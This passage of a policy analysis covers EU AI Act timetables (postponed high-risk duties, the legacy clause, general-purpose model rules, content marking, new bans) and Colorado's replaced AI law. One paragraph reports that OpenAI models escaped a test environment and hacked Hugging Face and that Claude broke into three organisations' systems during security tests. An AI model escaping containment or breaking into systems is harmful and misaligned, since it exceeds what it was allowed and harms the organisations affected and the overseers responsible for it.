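The governments' main argument was that a company cannot plan around a date it doesn't know. Suppose the maker of the CV-sorting software needs nine months to test its product and write the documentation. Six months' notice would be too short, so it would have to start at least three months before the Commission's decision, without knowing when that would be. It would probably look for signs of the timing or prepare for the earliest possible date. With a fixed date of 2 December 2027, it can count back nine months and start in early March.

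This argument is strong for companies with long development times and weaker for those that could finish in six months. Even the second group is no worse off with the fixed date, though, because the trigger could only have shortened the time companies had to comply. The people the duties protect, such as job applicants, might be worse off, because an early decision by the Commission would have protected them sooner.

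#### Who decides what is adequate

Germany also objected that nobody had defined "adequate". The Commission had listed the kinds of measures it had in mind, but not how many standards had to exist or how good they had to be. Suppose that in early 2027 cited standards covered quality management and risk management, and guidelines covered everything else. One official could reasonably call that adequate and another could reasonably refuse to certify it because no standard covered accuracy, so a company would have had to predict which view would prevail.

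The Commission alone would also have made the choice, although national authorities supervise most high-risk systems. Germany wanted any flexible timetable to include clear criteria and a stronger role for the member states and the AI Board, through which they coordinate. Germany did not raise a further problem, which is that the Commission writes the guidelines and decides whether to cite each standard, so it would have been judging the results of its own work. Refusing to certify readiness would have amounted to admitting that the Commission was late again.

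Companies that wanted more time could have pressed the Commission to withhold its decision, but the long-stop dates limited how much time they could gain. For listed uses, the maximum was about ten months, from late January to early December 2027.

#### What the trigger's supporters wanted

The trigger had supporters outside the Council. Niestadt lists SMEunited, which represents small businesses, and the European Economic and Social Committee, an official advisory body that includes employers and trade unions. SMEunited argued that small firms must be able to rely on standards and practical guidance before the duties apply. That argument seems right but incomplete. A large company can pay lawyers and engineers to work out what an undefined phrase requires, and a firm of 20 people often can't.

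But the Commission's version would not have given small firms that guarantee, because it had a long-stop date. Two telecommunications groups, Connect Europe and GSMA, asked for something closer to a true readiness rule, with the duties starting one year after the standards were in place. The duties might never have started under such a rule, because any company with experts on the drafting committee would have had an interest in slow progress.

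The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, took the opposite view from SMEunited. It asked for fixed deadlines on the two days that the Commission had proposed as long-stop dates. This was the best available outcome for a large company because it combined certainty with the latest start under serious consideration in the negotiations.

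#### The risk of a second delay

If the standards are late again, the fixed dates will arrive without them, and companies will ask for another postponement. The Commission's readiness trigger had the same weakness because it had the same long-stop dates. If the Commission had been unable to certify readiness in the summer of 2027, it would still have had to choose between enforcing the duties without standards and asking legislators for more time.

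The trigger might have helped a little by requiring the Commission to form an official view on whether the support measures were good enough. The absence of a decision by June 2027 would have been a public warning six months before the duties began. Legislators instead wrote in the preamble to the European Union's amending regulation that the Commission "should ensure" that the support measures are in place in due time, to provide legal certainty and avoid further delays. A preamble explains a law but creates no duties of its own, and the timetable stays the same if the Commission fails.

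Estonia had wanted a stronger rule, requiring the Commission to provide the standards and guidelines before the new deadlines. Denmark's request was a little more successful. The draft had accidentally postponed the Commission's own duty to publish guidance on which systems are high-risk, along with the companies' duties. The final text exempts the Commission's duty from the postponement, but by then the guidance was nearly six months late.

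#### Parliament reaches the same dates

The Council adopted its position, which included the fixed dates, on 13 March 2026. In the Council's *Council Agrees Position to Streamline Rules on Artificial Intelligence*, the presidency promised "greater legal certainty". On 18 March, Parliament's two lead committees backed the same dates by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. The full Parliament backed them on 26 March.

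Parliament's preference was consistent with its September 2025 resolution, passed two months before the proposal, which said that simplification must leave businesses with stable and predictable rules. The lopsided committee vote was on the whole report, which also contained a popular ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent, so the margin is a poor measure of how many members objected to the trigger itself.

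The legislators gave the late standards as their main reason for moving the date, but they chose new fixed dates and rejected a timetable that would keep adjusting to readiness. The new dates probably reflect a rough estimate of when the standards would be ready. Four weeks before the proposal, the standards bodies had set a target of late 2026, and 2 December 2027 is about 11 months after the end of that year. But the legislators did not give this explanation. They wrote only that the gap between the dates for listed uses and products was consistent with the gap in the original Act.

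### The change became law six days before the deadline

From late March 2026, the two institutions that had to agree on a new date both supported the same one. But the old date remained law until the whole bill passed, and the bill contained other changes that were more disputed.

Negotiators had expected to finish in late April. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a disagreement over Annex I held them up. Many manufacturers wanted their products to be subject only to their own sector's safety laws, not to the AI Act as well. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, told Soares that moving AI rules into those laws could delay the standards in those sectors.

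The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May that moved machinery out of the direct scope of the high-risk rules. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Other regulated products stayed under the AI Act.

Accounts of the law give different adoption dates because several more steps remained. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that Parliament approved the text on 16 June. The Council approved it on 29 June. The presidents of the two institutions signed it on 8 July, the date the Official Journal gives for Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The Journal published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties for listed uses were due to begin.

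The legislators made the amendment take effect three days after publication, instead of the default 20 days for EU regulations, citing the approaching deadline. Under the default, it would have taken effect on 13 August, eleven days after the high-risk duties were due to begin.

Finland had warned in February that adding new bans to the bill would push its adoption closer to August, and that companies needed to know the rules well before then. The legislators added the bans anyway. A company that followed the negotiations could have been fairly confident by April that the date would move, but one that waited for the law to appear in the Official Journal had less than two weeks' warning.

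In the made-up example of a firm's choice, preparing early costs 10, being caught unprepared costs 25 and preparing after a postponement costs 8, so waiting is cheaper only if the date has less than about a 12% chance of holding. After March 2026, many firms could reasonably have put the chance below that. Waiting also spared some firms work that is no longer required. Machinery makers no longer have to follow the AI Act's high-risk rules directly, small and medium-sized firms may now use a simplified quality management system, and legislators narrowed the definition of a safety component.

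The amendment left most of the duties unchanged, though, and on the day it took effect the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) advised clients not to treat the extension as a reason to wait. Whether clients follow this advice depends partly on how they interpret the history. A firm that believed the July 2025 refusal and spent money early has seen less prepared competitors get 16 more months.

### Systems launched before the new date

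The postponement also affects some systems permanently, because of the legacy clause in Article 111. Under the original Act, a high-risk system on the market before the duties began was exempt until its maker significantly changed its design. The cut-off for this exemption is the date the high-risk rules apply, so it moved when legislators postponed that date. Inside Privacy's *Digital Omnibus Package Series* noted this effect in the Commission's proposal.

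Under the original timetable, a CV-sorting program first sold in March 2026 would have been exempt, while one first sold in March 2027 would have had to comply from its first day on sale. Under the new timetable, both are exempt. The 16-month delay may therefore mean that the second program never has to comply, provided its design doesn't change significantly.

Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, told Soares that a hiring system that reaches the market before 2 December 2027 "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely" unless its maker substantially alters it. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory expected the same for a large share of the high-risk systems sold before that date.

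Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, called the clause a loophole but was more concerned about how companies would respond to it. The riskiest systems carry the most duties, so their makers avoid the most duties by launching early. Vranken expected companies to rush systems to market before late 2027. Since one lawful sale can exempt a whole model, a maker could sell a single unit in November 2027 and the rest in later years.

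The longer a design lasts, the stronger this incentive is. If a software company rebuilds its hiring tool every two years, launching in November 2027 exempts it only until about November 2029, when it has to do the work it avoided. The maker of a medical device whose design stays the same for ten years gains much more. A system rushed out unfinished may also fail or put off buyers, and some customers may insist on compliance whatever the law requires. Lagodinsky, Caroli and Vranken were speaking in April 2026 about launches that had not happened, so they had no figures for how many companies would respond this way.

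The clause may do more harm after the date than before it. The maker of an exempt system loses the exemption if it significantly changes the design, so it has a reason to put off large improvements, including ones that would make the system safer or less biased. Smaller updates don't end the exemption, but it will often be unclear which changes count as significant.

Austria's plan would have avoided most of this by starting the duties in August 2026 and delaying only the penalties. The cut-off for the exemption would then have stayed in August 2026. Companies would have had time to adapt without fines, and authorities could have guided them or asked for corrections in the meantime. But companies would have had to meet duties whose content was still uncertain, and some makers of biometric systems might have had no lawful way to sell a new product.

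The European Commission had already answered such criticism in its explanation of the proposal, where it wrote that the changes would reduce burdens without lowering the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. It expected the Act's effect on those rights to stay the same because the amendments would not change the requirements or the range of systems they covered.

For the timetable, the first half of that claim is largely right, because a system that falls under the rules in 2028 will face much the same requirements as it would have in 2026. The second half is hard to reconcile with the legacy clause, because the later cut-off exempts another 16 months of new systems for listed uses, some of them permanently. The effect is smaller for products, whose date moved by 12 months.

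Others criticised the law for changing too little. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments are "more cosmetic than real". She thinks they mainly gave the EU more time. Her complaint is compatible with Lagodinsky's, because a postponement can leave burdensome rules in place for future products while letting some current ones escape them.

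In its comments of February 2026, Spain objected that the clause left systems whose design did not change without effective oversight, and asked that all of them comply by 2 August 2030. That deadline already applied to systems intended for public authorities, and the postponement did not move it. Spain called its proposal highly desirable but not a red line, and the final law does not include it. A hiring tool made for a government ministry must therefore meet the requirements by August 2030, while one that a private employer bought in November 2027 does not have to, as long as its design stays the same.

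## The EU's dates for general-purpose models and content marking

The regulation that postponed the high-risk duties kept most of the AI Act's other dates. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, as planned. Most of the rules on disclosing AI-generated content also began to apply that day. Legislators gave existing products four more months to meet one of those rules and added two new bans.

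| Duty | Application date | Enforcement date | Products already on the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 | Must comply by 2 August 2027 |
| Telling users about chatbots, labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | No extra time |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | Must comply by 2 December 2026 |
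| Bans on AI for sexual images without consent and for child abuse material | 2 December 2026 | 2 December 2026 | No extra time |

Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it for authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content used in training. The Act treats the most advanced models as posing "systemic risk", a category that covers models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Developers of these models must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, and report serious incidents.

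Models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This is stricter than the legacy clause for high-risk systems, which can exempt an unchanged product permanently. But developers replace their leading models so often that many of the older ones will be off the market by then. The 2027 date will probably matter most for models that anyone can download, since people keep using those after the developer has replaced them.

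### A code in place of standards

Model developers also had no harmonised standards to follow, but the Act provided for a voluntary code of practice as a substitute and set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for it.

Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics and other interested parties (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). The Commission published it on 10 July, ten weeks late and 23 days before the duties began. The Commission's guidelines on who the rules cover followed on 18 July, and its template for the training summary on 24 July, nine days before developers had to use it (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). The duties still began on schedule, so the late support was not enough on its own to delay them.

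The Code was still much quicker to produce than the standards because it didn't have to go through the national standards institutes. It also has a weaker legal effect, since it gives developers an accepted way to demonstrate compliance but no presumption of compliance.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Anthropic. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign. The best-known Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are not on the list.

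Signing the Code has made little visible difference to what companies disclose. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, scored the documentation of 39 models. Signatories' models averaged 27.6 and the others 26.3. Signatories did better at explaining how people may use their models but worse on training data, perhaps because more of the non-signatories release their models openly. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found wide variation within both groups and attributed this to the Code's newness and the fact that nobody could yet be fined.

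The Code is voluntary, so providers faced no penalty for refusing to sign it. Signatories mainly gained a simpler way to deal with the regulator. EUbusiness reported that in the first year the AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces these rules, would work closely with providers, especially signatories, to help them comply.

### A year of duties without fines

Until August 2026, the AI Office could talk to developers but not compel them, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. Its access to new models depended on what each company offered. In May 2026, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had volunteered access to a model built for cybersecurity, but that Anthropic had not offered access to its Mythos model after four or five meetings about it.

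The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes the year more favourably. It says that developers sent information, held technical discussions with the office and improved how they assessed risks, and that most of the relevant developers were carrying out the Code. That may well be true, but outsiders can't check it because the exchanges are confidential.

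They can check the training summaries, because the Act requires developers to publish them. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after this requirement took effect. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found only a very brief description of the model's training data, similar to those for earlier models, and nothing close to the official template. It found the same for Google's Gemini 3 and for new models from Mistral.

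Several researchers have since counted the summaries. In March 2026, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reviewed five, none from OpenAI, Google or xAI. In July, Maynard's dataset of summaries that follow the template covered eleven models. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin published its count in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), five days after fines became possible, and has kept it up to date in *GPAI Training Transparency*.

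| When | Who counted | Summaries | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Blankvoort and colleagues | 5 reviewed | None from OpenAI, Google or xAI |
| July 2026 | Maynard | 11 models from 7 developers | None from Anthropic, Mistral or xAI |
| 7 August 2026 | AI Accountability Lab | 39 found | 20 models without one |
| Early December 2026 | AI Accountability Lab | 80 found | 46 models without one |

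The July and August counts aren't strictly comparable. Some of the increase may come from a more thorough search, since the lab found several summaries on obscure pages. The number of models also grew. Still, in August the lab found summaries from Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, although Maynard had found none from these companies shortly before. The timing suggests that many developers treated the enforcement date as the real deadline.

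The difficulty of writing a summary does not explain the delay well, since the Swiss AI Initiative, a publicly backed project with far less money than OpenAI or Google, published one that earned top marks from Blankvoort and colleagues. Large developers had other reasons to wait, because competitors and copyright holders suing over training data could learn from a detailed summary.

Many of the published summaries are thin. In August the lab mostly gave them a C for transparency and a C or D for usefulness, and it found that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. The researchers who made these judgements want more disclosure, and the AI Office may accept less.

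Companies that signed the Code haven't always published summaries either. Every company on the lab's December list of missing summaries has signed it. The lab may have checked those companies more closely than others, but Meta, which refused to sign, has published summaries for three models, and they received the same grades as most of Anthropic's.

### Marking AI-generated content

Article 50 of the Act applies to far more companies than the rules on models do. Since 2 August 2026, companies that offer chatbots have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* (Hamit, 2026) explains that anyone who publishes a deepfake professionally must label it. The same applies to AI-written text on matters of public interest that no human has properly reviewed.

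Makers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also build in marks that software can detect. Legislators relaxed only this part of Article 50. Under the European Union's amending regulation, an image generator launched in September 2026 needed the marks from its first day, while one launched in May 2026 had until 2 December. This short grace period gives companies much less reason to rush a product out before the deadline than the legacy clause for high-risk systems does.

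Official guidance was late here as well. The Commission finished its guidelines on 20 July, 13 days before the rules applied, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Article 50*. But companies again had a voluntary code, which the Commission and the AI Board accepted as an adequate way to show compliance. Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) notes that companies outside the code must show that their own methods meet the legal requirements.

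The evidence on whether firms were ready comes mostly from the firms themselves. About 190 organisations had signed the marking code by the end of July. TikTok reported that more than 3 billion videos on its platform already carried AI labels, Meta was labelling content on Facebook and Instagram, and Google was developing its own marking and detection systems. Google also warned that overlapping labels and notices could confuse people. None of this shows how many generators embed marks that survive copying or editing, and signing the code is only a promise to follow it. Small companies that neither signed nor announced anything are the most likely to be unprepared.

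National authorities are responsible for most of the enforcement. The AI Office covers only systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and those built into very large platforms or search engines. The European Commission acknowledged in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), published the day after the rules began, that success would depend on member states appointing the national authorities and giving them enough resources. Some states had missed the deadline for doing so a year earlier.

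### Two bans with little notice

In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms, after sexualised images made with X's Grok tool appeared on the network. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the images may have included child sexual abuse material. Legislators then added two bans to the bill that postponed the high-risk duties. One covers AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and the other covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material.

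The bans took effect on 2 December 2026, about four months after the amending regulation entered into force. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that they don't cover every system that can make such images. A provider breaks the law if it designed the system for that purpose, or if it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images without major technical changes.

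That wording is about as vague as the accuracy requirement for high-risk systems, and no harmonised standard explains it. The preamble lists examples, such as filtering outputs and removing harmful material from training data, but companies have to judge for themselves how much is enough. The regulation that contains these bans also gave makers of high-risk systems more time, partly because standards were missing. Legislators accepted the uncertainty for the bans, evidently because they thought the harm too serious to wait.

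### The first investigations

The Commission used its new powers within four weeks. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One went to companies that had neither published training summaries nor taken part in the informal discussions. The other concerned security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. A company that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

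By early August the Trinity College lab had found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. By December it had also found summaries from DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent. The Commission's requests may have prompted these later summaries, but it has not named the recipients.

Enforcement faced a harder test after accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The Commission later sent each company two formal requests and received the replies on 24 November, as KultureGeek's *L'Europe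 va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports.

In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or possibly in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

The companies may have a defence, because the Act exempts research and development before a product reaches the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think this exemption covers models in testing. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing but start to apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

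The official's reading is awkward because a developer would learn only after an escape that the law had applied to its precautions. The Commission has a better argument under Article 55, which requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce the risks of developing them as well as selling them. The breach would then be poor risk assessment, wherever the model was at the time. But if Article 55 covers everything that happens in a laboratory, it is unclear what the exemption still protects. The companies' defence is weaker for any model that was already on sale when they tested it.

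Timing could also be a problem, because the incidents disclosed in July took place while the duties applied but the Commission had no power to enforce them. If it tried to fine the companies for those incidents, a court might have to decide whether it can punish conduct from before it had that power. The answer would matter for other laws with a similar gap, because a firm has less reason to comply before the enforcement date if nobody can ever punish it for earlier violations.

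### Why these dates held

Several advantages could explain why the dates for the model rules held. The rules covered few companies, the Code took the place of standards, nobody could be fined for the first year, and some of the required work was close to what leading developers already did. The high-risk rules had almost none of these advantages, so comparing the two sets of rules doesn't show which advantages mattered. The marking rules and the bans are more useful comparisons because each had only some of them.

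A deadline can hold even when it applies to many companies, since Article 50 covers a very large number and most of it began on time. Having few companies to regulate may still have helped with the general-purpose model duties, because the AI Office can hold regular meetings with a few dozen developers but not with every firm that sells recruitment software. The European Commission also promised in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) to publish the list of signatories the day before the duties began. A public list makes preparation more likely if firms prepare when they expect their competitors to.

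A deadline can also hold without an agreed substitute for standards, since the bans had none. Having a substitute doesn't ensure compliance, as developers had an official template for training summaries and many ignored it for most of a year. The Code probably made the August 2025 date easier to defend, though. When European companies asked for a pause in early July, they could point to missing guidance, but the Commission published the Code a week later.

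The year without fines also made that date easier to keep, because companies that weren't ready had little to fear. But without fines, many of them put off the training summaries. Developers seem to have been quicker to comply with duties that resembled their existing work, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, but most of the evidence for this comes from the Commission itself.

Timing also helped keep the August 2025 date in place. The companies asked for their pause only a month before the model duties began, and the amendment that postponed the high-risk duties took more than eight months to pass, so even a sympathetic Commission could hardly have changed the law in time.

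That doesn't explain why the August 2026 enforcement date held, because legislators could have postponed it through a bill already before them and chose not to. By then the Code had been available for months and developers were partway through their year without fines. Meta rejected the Code but still published its training summaries, which suggests that the prospect of fines mattered more than the Code for that requirement. But Meta is only one company, and its behaviour is weak evidence of the legislators' reasons. They might have postponed enforcement if either the Code or the year without fines had been missing.

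## Colorado: a law postponed, then replaced before it applied

EU legislators postponed the high-risk rules but left most of the duties unchanged. Colorado's legislature postponed a similar law in 2025, then replaced it with a lighter one in 2026. Both Colorado laws concern AI that influences "consequential decisions", such as whether a person gets a job, a loan or medical care.

| Act | Signed | Date it set for the duties | Outcome |
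|---|---|---|---|
| SB 24-205 | 17 May 2024 | 1 February 2026 | The legislature moved the date |
| SB 25B-004 | 28 August 2025 | 30 June 2026 | The legislature replaced the duties |
| SB 26-189 | 14 May 2026 | 1 January 2027 | The date still stood in early December 2026 |

### A law signed with reservations

Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 law and attached a letter asking for changes. According to TSS Colorado's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*, he feared that its "complex compliance regime" would hold back the state's technology companies. He wanted Congress to pass a national law or, failing that, the state legislature to amend Colorado's.

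The Colorado governor's administration had already urged the bill's sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, to set up a task force instead. Rodriguez had helped draft an identical bill for Connecticut, but Connecticut's governor threatened to veto it, so Colorado went ahead alone. In a letter quoted by The Colorado Sun (2024), critics called many of the bill's requirements "vague and very broad". The attorney general's office, which would have to enforce the law, testified that the bill had too few safeguards.

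Companies had 21 months' notice, and Governor Polis welcomed the long interval as time to refine the law. But this made it harder for companies to use the time to prepare, because he was publicly asking legislators to change the duties companies were supposed to prepare for. Neither Polis nor Rodriguez appears to have based the February 2026 date on an estimate of when companies would be ready.

### How a rewrite became a new date

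Attempts to amend the law stalled in the legislature's regular session in early 2025. Polis then called a special session for August to force a settlement before the February deadline, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, But The FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026).

Rodriguez's bill for that session would originally have replaced the 2024 provisions with rules for "algorithmic decision systems", according to the Colorado General Assembly's *A Bill for an Act*. A rival bill would have limited the law to decisions about employment or public safety and moved its date to 1 August 2027. When none of the proposals could win enough support, Rodriguez cut his bill down to a postponement. The final text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025), changes "February 1, 2026" to "June 30, 2026" but keeps the bill's old title, which refers to increasing transparency for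 algorithmic systems. Plural Policy's *SB 25B-004* (2025) records that the Senate passed the bill on 25 August and the House passed it a day later.

The new date fell about seven weeks after the end of the legislature's next regular session, so legislators had one more chance to agree on a rewrite. They evidently chose the date to fit their own calendar.

Polis then convened a work group that included consumer advocates, technology companies, hospitals and school districts. The group negotiated with the June deadline in mind and in March produced a draft bill, the Colorado AI Policy Work Group's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026). The draft's label, "Version: KILO", suggests that there were ten earlier versions.

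The bill based on this draft became law within two weeks. The Colorado General Assembly's official record, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), shows that senators introduced it on 1 May and passed it by 34 votes to 1 on 7 May. The House passed it by 57 to 6 two days later, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The 2024 law had passed by narrower margins, 28 to 7 in the Senate and 41 to 22 in the House.

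### What early preparation was worth

Both laws distinguish *developers*, who make AI systems, from *deployers*, who use them to make decisions about people. The table compares the main duties, based on the text of the new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), and on two law firms' comparisons, Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) and National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026).

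| Subject | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Developers and deployers must take reasonable care to prevent it | No new duty, though older discrimination laws still apply |
| Risk management | Deployers must run a programme and assess each system's impact every year | No such duty |
| Reports to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovering discrimination | No such duty |
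| Information for deployers | Training, risks of discrimination | Intended uses, kinds of training data, known limits, important updates |
| Notice before a decision | Required, including any right to opt out of profiling | Required, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| After an unfavourable decision | An explanation and an appeal | An explanation within 30 days, correction of wrong data, and human review where "commercially reasonable" |
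| Following a recognised framework | Part of a legal defence | No defence |
| Small businesses | An exemption | No exemption |

A large employer that uses CV-sorting software and spent 2025 preparing for the 2024 law would have paid for an impact assessment and a risk management programme that the new law does not require. It might also have adopted ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI, because the 2024 law gave companies a defence against the attorney general if they followed such a framework and found and fixed their own violations. The new law has no such defence. The European Commission had also judged the standard unsuitable for the AI Act's rules on quality management.

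Some of the work remained useful. The employer still needs a list of its AI tools, a notice for applicants and a way to explain rejections. It must also keep records for three years and train reviewers who can overrule the software. Jones Walker advises companies to keep their testing programmes too, as sound practice. But an employer that waited avoided the assessment and the programme. In the made-up example of a firm's choice, the prospect of lighter duties raised the credibility a date needs from about 12% to about 35%. From the day Polis signed the first law, Colorado's companies had reason to expect lighter duties.

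Small employers are an exception, since those exempt under the 2024 law now have duties. For them the replacement made the law heavier.

Read literally, the new act may have let the 2024 law's duties begin on 30 June 2026 and last until the end of the year. The act delays almost all of its own provisions until 1 January 2027, and its list of exceptions does not mention the repeal of those duties. Law firms generally write instead that the 2024 law never took effect, and Morrison Foerster (2026) advised clients in May that it would not. The discrepancy probably makes little practical difference, because a court order bars the attorney general from enforcing the duties.

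### Rules due on the day companies must comply

The new law requires the attorney general, Phil Weiser, to adopt rules on explanations, corrections and human review by 1 January 2027. Companies' duties begin that same day, whether or not he has adopted the rules. If Weiser used all the time allowed, a company might not learn what an adequate explanation contains until the day it first had to give one.

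The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* gives the rulemaking timetable, which also covers a separate new law on chatbots. The Attorney General's office published proposed rules on 11 August and promised a revised draft by 23 September, but released it on 6 October, 13 days late.

The law applies only to tools that "materially influence" a decision. If a promotion tool scores the candidates, and the manager looks at the scores but also interviews everyone and reads their files, the law alone doesn't make clear whether the tool has influenced the choice enough to count. National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) explains that under the October draft it presumably has, if the manager saw the scores and the decision matches them. The employer may try to prove otherwise, but that could be burdensome. The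 draft also required rejection notices to disclose any score the employer had used. Employers would have to acknowledge a request for human review within 10 days and finish the review within 45.

Business groups asked for more time. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that obligations under the rules should begin no earlier than twelve months after the final version is published. The start date would then depend on when the rules were published, with no latest date by which obligations had to begin. The Chamber proposed a grace period or staged dates as alternatives. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports similar objections from technology and banking groups.

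In a letter with the October draft, the attorney general's office promised only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw objected that such a promise does not bind the office later and that nobody had defined the phrase. The complaint is fair, but the law already gives companies more reliable protection. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. An employer that makes an honest mistake in its first rejection notices can probably fix them and avoid a fine of up to $20,000 per violation.

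By contrast, the privacy organisation EPIC, together with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay, called for stronger rules. According to The Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026), consumer advocates at the public hearing on 26 October warned against changes that would make it harder for people to understand a decision or correct the data behind it. Officials did not discuss a later or staged start.

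The legislature wrote the 1 January 2027 start date into the law, so the attorney general could at most have delayed the additional requirements in the rules. Compliance Hub (2026) notes that legislators do not meet again until 11 January, ten days after the duties begin, so only another special session could have moved the date in time.

Weiser's office adopted the rules on 19 November, six weeks before the deadline. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that a company that refuses human review as commercially unreasonable must support the refusal with specific evidence. The rules also cover debt collection. They do not read "materially influence" narrowly, and Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) warns that AI rankings may count even when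 a manager makes the final choice.

As of early December the rules were adopted but not yet final. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), the attorney general must still issue a formal legal opinion, and the office must file it with the rules for publication. The rules become final 20 days after publication, so the state must publish them by 12 December for them to be final on 1 January.

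### A compliance date without an enforcement date

Even if the rules are final on time, nobody knows when the attorney general may begin to enforce the law, because of a lawsuit over the version that legislators have since replaced.

On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Weiser in federal court, arguing that the 2024 law was unconstitutional. On 24 April, four months after a presidential order criticised such laws, the Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent outcomes that were worse for one race or sex, even when nobody intended them, and by exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

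The two sides agreed to pause the case. On 27 April Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved an arrangement with several steps:

1. The attorney general adopts the final rules.
2. Within 28 days, xAI asks for a *preliminary injunction*, an order that would block enforcement while the case continues.
3. The court rules on that request.
4. Fourteen days after the ruling, the attorney general's promise not to enforce the law runs out.

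The arrangement covers both the 2024 law and any replacement, and it rules out investigations as well as penalties. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) adds that the protection depends on when a violation happens. If the court rejected xAI's request on 1 March 2027, the attorney general could act on violations from 16 March onwards, but never on those between 1 January and 15 March. After the 60 days allowed for corrections, the first lawsuit over an ordinary violation could come in mid-May.

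This is more generous to companies than the EU's year without fines for general-purpose models. The Commission may still try to punish conduct from that year, but the Colorado order rules out penalties for conduct during the period it covers.

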